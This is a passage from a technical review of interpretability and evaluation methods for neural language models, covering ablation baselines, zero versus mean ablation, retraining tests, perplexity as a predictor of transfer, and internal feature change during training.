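Rethmeier and colleagues report no results for removing random sets of neurons of equal size, and no repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance. These omissions matter because training F1 fell by similar amounts for the last three groups in the table (3.79%, 4.99% and 3.71%), although the removed neurons held very different shares of the activation mass (0.004%, 83% and 3%). If removing any 20 neurons from this network lowers training F1 by about 4%, the drops are no evidence about these particular neurons.

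Activation mass also seems to be a poor measure of which neurons the classifier needs. Removing the gained neurons, which have 3% of the mass, lowered test F1 by 2.7 times as much as removing the 20 neurons with 83%. But the loss per neuron was smaller for the gained neurons, at about 0.05% compared with 0.07% for the most active. Removing sets of equal size would have avoided this ambiguity. Mass may mislead because it adds up activations over all tokens, while the classifier uses only the state after the last token. A neuron that stays near its maximum in both favourable and unfavourable reviews has a very large mass but doesn't help to tell them apart.

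The 740 "dead" neurons were active too. A neuron that stays at −0.95 on every favourable review would never have the highest activation on a token, but the classifier could use it as easily as one at 0.95. Pruning the group changed F1, which would not have happened if all of its neurons had been inactive.

The reason the score rose is less clear. The pruned neurons may have added noise, as Rethmeier and colleagues believe. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of transfer between languages, also lists the removal of interfering components among the reasons why a model can score well with most of its attention heads set to zero. But removing half of the classifier's inputs can also shift all its scores at once, so that more reviews clear the cut-off for a positive label. Suppose 50 of 100 reviews are positive, and the classifier finds 38 of them with 7 false positives, for an F1 of 0.80.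 If pruning raises every score by the same amount, the classifier might find 42 with 10 false positives, for an F1 of 0.82. That is a relative gain of 2.9%, though the order of the reviews by score is unchanged. The area under the ROC curve would separate the two explanations, because it depends only on that order.

The paper's own numbers cast doubt on the overfitting explanation. Rethmeier and colleagues used 400,000 tokens of review text, and if activation mass is a sum over tokens, 0.004% of it equals about 16 average wins. Twenty neurons shared that amount, so each probably won one token, or a handful if the activations were weak. A neuron that wins once has a one-word list whatever else it does, so the short lists don't show specialisation. So few winning activations are also unlikely to have been worth 3.79% of training F1. The loss more likely came from the rest of these neurons'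 activity, which TX-Ray discards. Overfitted neurons would also be somewhat surprising in a network that the experimenters had stopped training to avoid overfitting.

The idea of backups is reasonable, but removing one group at a time can't test it, because the dependence shows only when a neuron and its backup are both removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows this problem in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model in which some components take over when others fail. Ranking components by the effect of removing each alone identified the backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the method of removal. A ranking that took joint removals into account reached 0.94 to 0.97.

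A more basic problem for measuring transfer is that none of the four groups was selected by Hellinger distance, TX-Ray's measure of how much a neuron changed. Two were selected by activation mass and two by whether a neuron won any tokens. Testing the distance would mean ranking the 675 shared neurons by it, then pruning equal numbers from the top, from the bottom and at random.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Removing half of the layer did not lower the classifier's score on test reviews, which is useful to anyone who wants a smaller network. The gained neurons did contribute to classifying unseen reviews, and their effect can't be due only to the number of neurons removed, because removing 740 others raised the score. So whether a neuron gains tokens after fine-tuning seems to have some connection with the task. Measuring the strength of that connection would require a comparison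 with removing random sets of neurons.

### How much a random set costs

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses such a baseline to test GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In Huang's task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang removed each head in turn on 100 examples, picked the five whose removal did the most damage, and measured their effect again on 100 other examples. On average, removing one of the five lowered the natural logarithm of the right word's probability by 0.412. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029; 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113, and none reached 0.412. Some random removals slightly improved the predictions, which is a reason to be careful with a gain like TX-Ray's +2.80%.

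Huang used probabilities because accuracy can hide an effect. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so its confidence could fall a lot before any answer changed. F1 has the same weakness, so the 0.00% change in test F1 after pruning the 20 least active neurons may mean that the test predictions didn't depend on those neurons, or only that few reviews' scores crossed the classification cut-off.

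The damage from removing a random set of units is hard to predict. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) removed eight selected heads from a model with 410 million parameters, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task about weighing reports. Removing random sets with the same number of heads per layer lowered it by only 0.8 points. By contrast, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an average loss of 7.88% from ablating the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical pattern. Ablating random units caused a loss of 5.82%, so nearly three quarters of the damage did not depend on which units were chosen.

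One random set isn't enough, because results vary between sets. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five random attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on school maths problems by 5.99% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.82%. Ablating the five heads selected for that task lowered it by 40.6%, well beyond the random variation. All of TX-Ray's changes are smaller than the random average. The comparison is loose because the network and task are so different, but it shows why changes of a few percent need a measured baseline.

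A set whose removal does more damage than removing random sets may still have no special connection with the task. Huang subtracted the effect of removing the five heads on an arithmetic task from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, which 7.8% of random sets would match or exceed. In a larger run with 500 examples, it fell to 0.056, which 27.4% of random sets would match or exceed. Removing the heads hurts copying, but it may hurt many other tasks about as much.

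Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked into this for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models of up to four billion parameters. A circuit is a set of components that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Li and Subramani built one for each task from the components that an attribution method (a cheap estimate of what replacing a component would do) ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They removed each circuit and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size and composition:

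necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

When the components were attention heads and whole layers of neurons, most circuits passed this test, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

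The second result is encouraging for TX-Ray, which also works with single neurons. But Rethmeier and colleagues measured only sentiment classification after pruning, so we can't tell from the drops whether a neuron matters for sentiment specifically or for processing text in general. Testing the same pruned networks on a second task, such as sorting the reviews by film genre, would help distinguish the two.

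Li and Subramani also found that the two attribution methods picked quite different neurons for the same task. On average, only 16% of the neurons that either method chose were chosen by both. Yet in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, both methods' neuron circuits passed the removal test, with average necessity scores of 0.57 and 0.52. Passing a removal test therefore doesn't mean that a measure has found the only correct set of neurons.

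### Removing and retraining

Pruning neurons also puts a network in a state that didn't occur during training. If the F1 score falls, the network may have lost information, or its remaining parts may work poorly in that unfamiliar state.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took a standard image classifier with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every test image with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, which averaged 63.53% accuracy over five runs. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

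In a test called remove-and-retrain, an explanation method ranks the pixels of each image by importance. The researcher replaces the top-ranked share in both the training and test images, trains new networks on the altered images, and checks whether accuracy falls further than when randomly chosen pixels are replaced. Many popular methods did no better than random choice. Only two, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

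Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining creates its own problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one the explanation describes. Their experiment on artificial data shows how much this can matter. Each example consists of 16 numbers, only four of which carry information about the label, and all 16 contain noise from a shared source in different proportions. Hooker and colleagues removed numbers in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that retraining evaluates the ranking correctly.

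Given the formula for the data, a linear model can also use the 12 uninformative numbers to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. If the original model did this, its accuracy fell because it relied on those numbers. In that case, the test without retraining correctly showed what the model used, which is what a claim about learning in fine-tuning has to get right. The test with retraining correctly showed which numbers in the data were informative.

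Redundancy is another difficulty, because a retrained network can switch between inputs that carry the same information, and accuracy may hold until the last of them is gone. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove inputs in steps and look for a sudden drop. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) add that the method takes a lot of compute, introduces new biases and can't evaluate the explanation of a single image. They describe two newer tests, F-Fidelity and R-Fidelity, which remove only some of the relevant and irrelevant pixels at a time and may include some fine-tuning to keep the model stable. These tests need less compute and are less sensitive to strange inputs, but Singh and colleagues object that they still rely on altering the model under study.

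Retraining would be even less informative for pruned neurons than for pixels. An LSTM that lost 20 of its 1,500 units could probably relearn their function with the other 1,480. F1 would recover whether or not the original network had depended on those 20, so we couldn't use the recovery to judge whether TX-Ray had picked the right ones.

### What replaces a removed neuron

The alternative to retraining is to put something less disruptive than zero in the neuron's place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output on an input x into two parts:

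h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average output over some reference texts, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on input x. Setting the output to zero removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, which removes only δ(x). Resampling replaces it with the component's output on a different input, which leaves μ roughly in place but makes δ(x) wrong.

Suppose an invented neuron outputs 0.90 at the end of favourable reviews and 0.86 at the end of unfavourable ones, and the classifier multiplies this output by 2 before adding it to the other evidence. The classifier gives one favourable review an 80% probability of being favourable. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the total by 1.80 and the probability to 40%, so the label flips. Setting it to its average of 0.88 lowers the total by only 0.04, and the probability stays at 79%. The neuron looks crucial when set to zero and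 nearly irrelevant when set to its average. Both results are correct, because the classifier relies on the neuron's constant output, but the neuron contributes almost nothing to telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such choices can greatly change the score of a well-known circuit. The circuit lets GPT-2 complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. Its discoverers had replaced the components outside the circuit with averages, and found that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to replace whole components or single connections between them. Some combinations gave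 scores above 100% and others below 0%. Resampled values gave systematically lower scores than averages.

Miller and colleagues also show that the choice of ablation method can determine which circuit counts as correct. Their example is a tiny transformer that computes, at each position, what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". Its workings are known because a program wrote its weights directly. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing destroys it and makes the output wrong. They conclude that a circuit can be called correct only for a given set of prompts and a given ablation method.

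Resampling can also miss important parts of a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), one task used pairs of prompts about computer code with the same variable name. Inserting activations from one prompt into the other left the name unchanged, so the test missed the part of the circuit that copies it. Good scores were easier to get with resampling than with averages, but the circuits were less satisfactory.

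Recent results are mixed on how much the choice of replacement value matters. Li and Subramani repeated their removals with averages in place of zeros. For circuits of heads and layers, the accuracy losses with zeros and with averages had a correlation of 0.97, and the average necessity changed only from 0.56 to 0.59 with one of the attribution methods. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was lower, at 0.86 and 0.80 for the two attribution methods, but it rose above 0.9 when they kept only neurons that recurred in more of the examples. Their main conclusions held either way. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), by contrast, some circuits found by resampling failed under mean ablation of everything outside them. Two circuits for completing computer documentation had an accuracy of 0.00, while a third, in another model, still had 0.92.

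*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* suggests that the replacement value matters more when average activations are far from zero. In five of the seven models compared, losses under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in those models were close to zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's average activations were often far from zero, and its correlation was only 0.541.

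TX-Ray's 20 most active neurons probably resemble the GPT-2 case. Rethmeier and colleagues selected them because their high positive outputs had a large sum, so their averages are likely to be well above zero, and pruning them removes a large constant signal as well as any information they carry about a review. Part of the 1.43% loss in test F1 may come from removing that constant. Replacing the 20 outputs with their averages on the training reviews, and doing the same for random sets of 20 neurons, would show how much of the loss reflects knowledge about sentiment, without retraining.

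## When does perplexity predict how well a model transfers?

Agreement with perplexity supports a new measure of transfer only if perplexity predicts transfer. The evidence suggests that it does so reliably only when models learn from the same data with the same objective, without further training. After fine-tuning, a model with lower perplexity can perform worse. This matters for TX-Ray because Rethmeier and colleagues applied it to a fine-tuned network as well as an unchanged one.

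### Choosing a model to fine-tune

*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores available at the end of pretraining can identify which of two models of the same size will perform better after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, the learning rate (how large a step each update takes) and the choice of data. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions with retrieved documents provided, and answering questions from memory.

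Fifty model variants form 1,225 pairs. A predictor's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the model that does better after fine-tuning, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Predictor | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot score with documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
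| Learned combination | 75.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% |

Span-corruption perplexity measures how well a model fills gaps in a text instead of how well it predicts the next token. The test hides 15% of the tokens, in runs averaging three, and the model restores them from the text on both sides. For the few-shot score, the model answers questions with a retrieved document and five worked examples in the prompt. The learned combination is a classifier that takes as input five such scores for both models in a pair. Zeng and colleagues trained it on pairs from 60% of the variants, tested it on pairs from the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

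Perplexity became less accurate as the difference between the paired models after fine-tuning grew, so near-ties don't explain its poor result. The few-shot score and the learned combination went from close to chance on the fifth of pairs with the smallest difference to about 90% accuracy on the fifth with the largest.

An accuracy of 35% also means that perplexity is informative, but in the wrong direction. Always picking the model with the higher perplexity would be right in roughly 62% to 67% of pairs, about as often as using span-corruption perplexity. The learned combination relied more on perplexity than on two few-shot scores that were more accurate on their own, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that it was using this negative relationship.

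### Why the ranking reverses

The training objectives explain part of the reversal. The ordinary objective trains a model to predict text from left to right, which is what perplexity measures. Span corruption trains a model to fill gaps instead, which raises its perplexity but tends to help with later fine-tuning. The variant with the highest perplexity, 3.27, was a span-corruption model, and its fine-tuned commonsense score of 75.3 was among the best. A variant with the ordinary objective had a perplexity of 2.53 but scored only 69.8.

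But the objective can't be the whole explanation. Thirty-five of the variants used the same data, five for each of seven objectives, and each set of five differed only in learning rate. This gives 70 pairs that share both data and objective. According to the scores Zeng and colleagues published for each variant, the model with the lower perplexity did worse on commonsense after fine-tuning in 56 of these pairs and better in eight. The other six are ties at the published rounding. Among the variants that mixed span corruption with the ordinary objective, for example, a tenfold increase in learning rate raised perplexity from 2.53 to 2.62 and the fine-tuned score from 70.4 to 73.4.

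These 70 pairs come from only 35 models, so they are far from independent. All the variants also started from the same pretrained model, and the pattern might differ for models trained from scratch. Still, the pattern is too consistent for the choice of objective to explain.

Perplexity can also mislead when the test text includes material that the downstream tasks don't require. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code and scientific papers as well as web pages. A variant trained only on web pages had a perplexity of 2.75, against 2.54 for a matching variant trained on a broader mixture, but it scored slightly higher on commonsense tasks after fine-tuning, at 71.6 against 70.9. That difference may be noise, but the higher perplexity didn't hurt the model on these tasks, which require no knowledge of code or scientific papers.

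### Models that learn from the same data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some came from transformers such as Llama, and others from Mamba, a design that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. For each checkpoint they compared the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. They found that the two usually follow a curve of this form:

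L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss per byte instead of per token so that they could compare models that split text into different tokens.

Different kinds of model fall on nearly the same curve, which is more informative than the curve's smooth shape. Replacing Llama with Mamba barely moved the curve, as was also the case for changes to model size, context length and optimiser settings. Changing the tokeniser usually had only a minor effect. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it a little. So if two models learned from the same data and have the same loss on general text, they should have nearly the same loss on the test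 questions.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and make the stronger claim that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. They rely on this claim to judge changes in model design by pretraining loss alone, and restrict their method to research that changes the model but not the data.

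The stronger version goes beyond what Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured. A model can assign more probability to the right answer and still choose a wrong one. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, even though the curve fit its loss there as well as it did elsewhere. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably as models grew.

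They also show that comparing perplexity between small models takes a lot of tuning. At four million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only four settings at each size, they saw no regular relationship between size and loss. They needed 256 to estimate the relationship accurately. A difference in perplexity between two small networks may therefore only reflect better tuning of one of them. Any check of a neuron-level measure against perplexity across small networks has to rule this out first.

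The results of Zeng and of Mayilvahanan are compatible because the two studies covered different training objectives and measured different outcomes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied only models trained to predict the next token, and measured test loss without changing the weights. Zeng and colleagues compared seven objectives and measured scores after fine-tuning. The difference in what they measured is probably more important, because perplexity also failed to predict the scores for the 70 pairs that shared data and objective.

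Fine-tuning reversed the ranking of the two variants with perplexities of 2.53 and 3.27 on commonsense questions. Before fine-tuning, with one worked example in the prompt, the lower-perplexity variant led by 61.6 to 56.5. After fine-tuning, it trailed by 69.8 to 75.3. On questions with retrieved documents, though, it already trailed before fine-tuning, by 35.0 to 42.5, so even scores from unchanged weights don't always follow perplexity when the objectives differ.

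### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can break the link between perplexity and transfer even for checkpoints from a single training run. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found such a case in OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model's benchmark scores improved steadily with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen rate doesn't explain the decline.

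Checkpoints from one run differ in more than the amount of text, however, because the learning rate falls as pretraining proceeds. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity on ordinary web text again. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. They call this progressive sensitivity, and it can be written as a sum:

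perplexity after the change = perplexity before it + damage from the change

With more pretraining, a model's perplexity before fine-tuning falls, but the amount that fine-tuning adds to it rises. As a hypothetical example, suppose three successive checkpoints have perplexities of 30, 26 and 24, and fine-tuning adds 2, 3 and 6, giving 32, 29 and 30. The middle checkpoint is now the best, although the last one had the lowest perplexity before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues found this U shape, in which the final perplexity falls and then rises with more pretraining, both when they added noise to the weights and when they fine-tuned the model. Larger changes to the weights made the rise begin earlier in pretraining.

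Springer and colleagues didn't see this effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, even though its performance on some text benchmarks declined. Making smaller changes to the weights also limited the damage, but then the model learned less of the new task.

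Two checkpoints can differ in how easily fine-tuning damages them, and perplexity before fine-tuning doesn't measure this difference. If a measure of internal change ranked the OLMo checkpoints differently than perplexity does, that measure might be better for choosing which one to fine-tune.

### A fine-tuned score can be the weak link

When perplexity and a fine-tuned score disagree, the fine-tuned score may be the flawed measure. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) compared 27 small models with 16 million parameters each. They trained one in the usual way and 26 by federated learning, which keeps the training data on many separate machines. Perplexity on held-out text ranged from 89 to 384. After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the scores ranged only from 50.0 to 53.1, and their correlation with perplexity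 was −0.28.

Großer and colleagues also fine-tuned five networks with random weights and no pretraining, which scored between 50.9 and 52.6. Pretraining hardly affected the fine-tuned score here, so neither perplexity nor anything else about the pretraining could have predicted it well. An experiment that compares a transfer measure with fine-tuned scores should include untrained networks, because if they score as well as the pretrained ones, a low correlation is not evidence against the measure.

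Großer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can be a misleading way to compare pretraining methods. They prefer to measure perplexity directly on the GLUE texts, which ranked the models in almost the same order as the original perplexity, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But they had used the original perplexity as their standard of quality, so the result shows that perplexity on one body of text agrees with perplexity on another. It doesn't show whether either predicts anything a user would care about.

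Their other fine-tuning results are also easy to misread. When they froze the network and trained only a classifier on top of it, the correlation between perplexity and the GLUE score was 0.42, which they present as the closest match among the fine-tuning methods. But lower perplexity and higher GLUE scores are better, so a positive correlation means that models with worse perplexity tended to score somewhat higher.

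### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Even without fine-tuning, perplexity can rank models wrongly when they face inputs unlike those they trained on. Veličković and colleagues trace this to the way perplexity trades accuracy against confidence. In their simplified two-way choice, suppose a second model has a higher confidence, c′, than the first. The accuracy a′ at which it has the same perplexity as the first is

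a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

where L is the natural logarithm of the first model's perplexity. If the first model is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence, L is 0.50. A model with 99% confidence then has to be right 89% of the time to draw level. As confidence approaches certainty, the required accuracy approaches 100%.

Perplexity can also improve when a model becomes less accurate. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but has only 60% confidence in its answers. If its confidence rises to 80%, its perplexity improves even if its accuracy drops to 74%.

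Veličković and colleagues tested whether such reversals occur in practice by training a transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings in the same length range, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the F1 score, so checkpoints with lower perplexity generally had higher F1 scores. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The checkpoint that was most accurate on these longer strings had one of the worst perplexities on them and was among the most confident.

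Veličković and colleagues chose this task because the rule is simple but hard for transformers to apply to longer strings. The task shows that perplexity can fail to predict transfer when the input changes, but not how often this happens with ordinary language. Moving from Wikipedia to film reviews, as in TX-Ray's zero-shot experiment, is a much milder change than making the input eight times as long.

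Their theorem about copying bits concerns a different weakness, the averaging in perplexity. The proof takes a long string that a model copies correctly and confidently, then flips one bit. For the transformers the theorem covers, changing a small enough share of the input hardly changes the output probabilities, as long as the last symbol stays the same. The model therefore still produces the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.

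Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives a probability of 0.999 to each bit of the original. On the altered string, the flipped bit gets a probability of 0.001 and a surprise of 6.9 in natural logarithms, which adds only 0.007 to the average. The perplexity is about 1.008, compared with 1.001 for the original. Training has the same problem. As the loss on the altered string approaches zero, so does the gradient that would correct the weights, so the model can't learn to copy both strings.

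### Abilities that a single number hides

Perplexity also averages over abilities. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined how compressing a model to make it cheaper to run affects its financial skills. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B using six methods. Some store the weights less precisely (quantisation), and others set many weights to zero (pruning). They compared perplexity on Wikipedia text with the loss of performance on classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, and on questions that require calculations from company reports.

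For classification, the six methods ranked in the same order by perplexity as by lost performance. Two unrelated rankings of six items would match by chance only once in 720 cases, so this is good evidence that perplexity tracks the damage to classification. For numerical questions, the rankings differed. A quantisation method called GPTQ had better perplexity than another called AWQ, but did worse on all the numerical tasks.

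GPTQ may have had an advantage in the perplexity test because Ye and colleagues measured perplexity on text from WikiText, the same source as the sample that both methods processed during compression. GPTQ uses this sample to decide how to round the weights, so its rounding may have suited the test text particularly well, whereas AWQ uses the sample only to set scaling factors. Even without this advantage, one perplexity value couldn't have shown that the pruning method Wanda preserved much of the model's ability to classify but little of its ability to give correct numerical answers.

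Part of that collapse occurs when the model writes an answer, which perplexity on a fixed text doesn't test. When researchers calculate perplexity this way, the model predicts every token from the correct preceding text, even if its last prediction was wrong. When the model writes an answer, it continues from its own output, so errors can build up. The most damaged pruned model reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on about 45% of the questions, often repeating itself or becoming incoherent, while the uncompressed models usually reached it on fewer than 4%. Measuring the perplexity of the generated answers wouldn't reliably expose the problem either. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict.

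## Do a model's internal features change when its loss changes?

Perplexity can rank finished models wrongly, and it can also fail to reflect changes inside a single model during training. In small networks that learn arithmetic, a general method can form over thousands of epochs while the loss stays flat. In language models, the fastest internal changes and the steepest improvement in prediction tend to occur in the same short period near the start of training, which makes agreement between them hard to interpret. Rethmeier and colleagues had only three snapshots of one network. Other researchers have tracked training much more closely, and the most useful experiments also test whether the internal change affects the model's output.

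### Progress under a flat loss

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case of divergence between features and loss. The team trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got the training pairs right but did poorly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

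Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock with 113 hours, and adds by rotation. It does this at five speeds, which they call key frequencies. The score (logit) for a candidate answer c is roughly

score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113

with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer may come close to 1 at one frequency but not at all five, so the right answer gets the highest total.

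Knowing the algorithm made it possible to measure how far it had developed at any earlier epoch. Two measures do this using a Fourier transform, which splits the network's scores into waves of different frequencies. The measures differ in which waves they keep.

- For restricted loss, they keep the constant term and the waves that make up the sine and cosine of wₖ(a + b) at the five key frequencies, set everything else to zero, and compute the loss. A low value means that the circular method is enough by itself.
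- For excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies, keep the rest, and compute the loss on the training pairs. A high value means that the network needs the circular method even for pairs it could have memorised.

Excluded loss can rise while ordinary loss stays the same, as in this simplified choice between two answers. Suppose the right answer to a training pair leads the wrong one by 10 points, of which memorisation supplies 9 and the circular method 1. Later the lead is still 10, but memorisation supplies 2 and the circular method 8. The ordinary loss, ln(1 + e^−lead), is 0.00005 both times. Excluded loss is calculated without the circular method's contribution, so the lead falls from 9 to 2 and the loss rises from 0.0001 to 0.13.

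In the real network, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute this drop to weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step and gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never generalised.

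A divergence like this could mean that the loss doesn't reflect real progress, or that the internal measure tracks something that doesn't affect the output. Excluded loss helps distinguish these possibilities because it is an ablation. It rose during the plateau, which means that removing the key frequencies did more and more damage, so the network was relying on them before its test loss improved. In the finished network, removing any one key frequency also raised the loss considerably, removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing five non-key frequencies at each epoch of the plateau would provide a baseline for the rise.

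But the measures depend on hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the mechanism in the fully trained model and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to remove. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the test loss will drop and apply only to small networks on one task. The plateau also depends on scarce data, because training and test loss fall together when there are enough training pairs.

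*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that doesn't require a full account of the algorithm. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a network with one hidden layer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 31. They measured the share of the variation in its hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b, which they call the Fourier fraction. They chose the training window in advance, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, and repeated the run 20 times. In every run, training loss varied by less than 8% within the window, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

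A higher Fourier fraction doesn't prove that the hidden activations have become more useful, so at each snapshot the researchers also fitted a new output layer to the training pairs, without installing it in the network, and scored it on the held-out pairs. This new layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The hidden activations therefore supported the right answers well before the network's own output layer produced them.

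This divergence is weaker than the one Nanda and colleagues found, because only the training loss was flat. Held-out accuracy would also have shown the learning without a look inside the model, though later than the refitted layer did. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also chose an update rule that moves the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving while the loss is flat, though the movement may not be useful.

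### Induction heads and a sudden drop

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that the formation of induction heads coincides with a visible change in the loss. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict it. In a standard transformer this takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's representation, so the induction head can find the token that came after "Mrs".

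Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They scored each attention head on sequences of random tokens that repeat, where the only way to predict the next token is to look back. They also measured how much each model benefits from context by subtracting its average loss at the 500th token of a text from that at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss briefly fell faster, producing a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little benefit from context.

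The average loss showed only the net effect. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models got better at completing "Dursleys" during this window but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads caused the improvement, since unrelated quantities also change quickly and then level off at the same time as a network learns. Olsson and colleagues note that they had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, which makes a coincidence less surprising. They also suggest a possible common cause, which is that the model learns at this point to combine its layers. This would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that use context.

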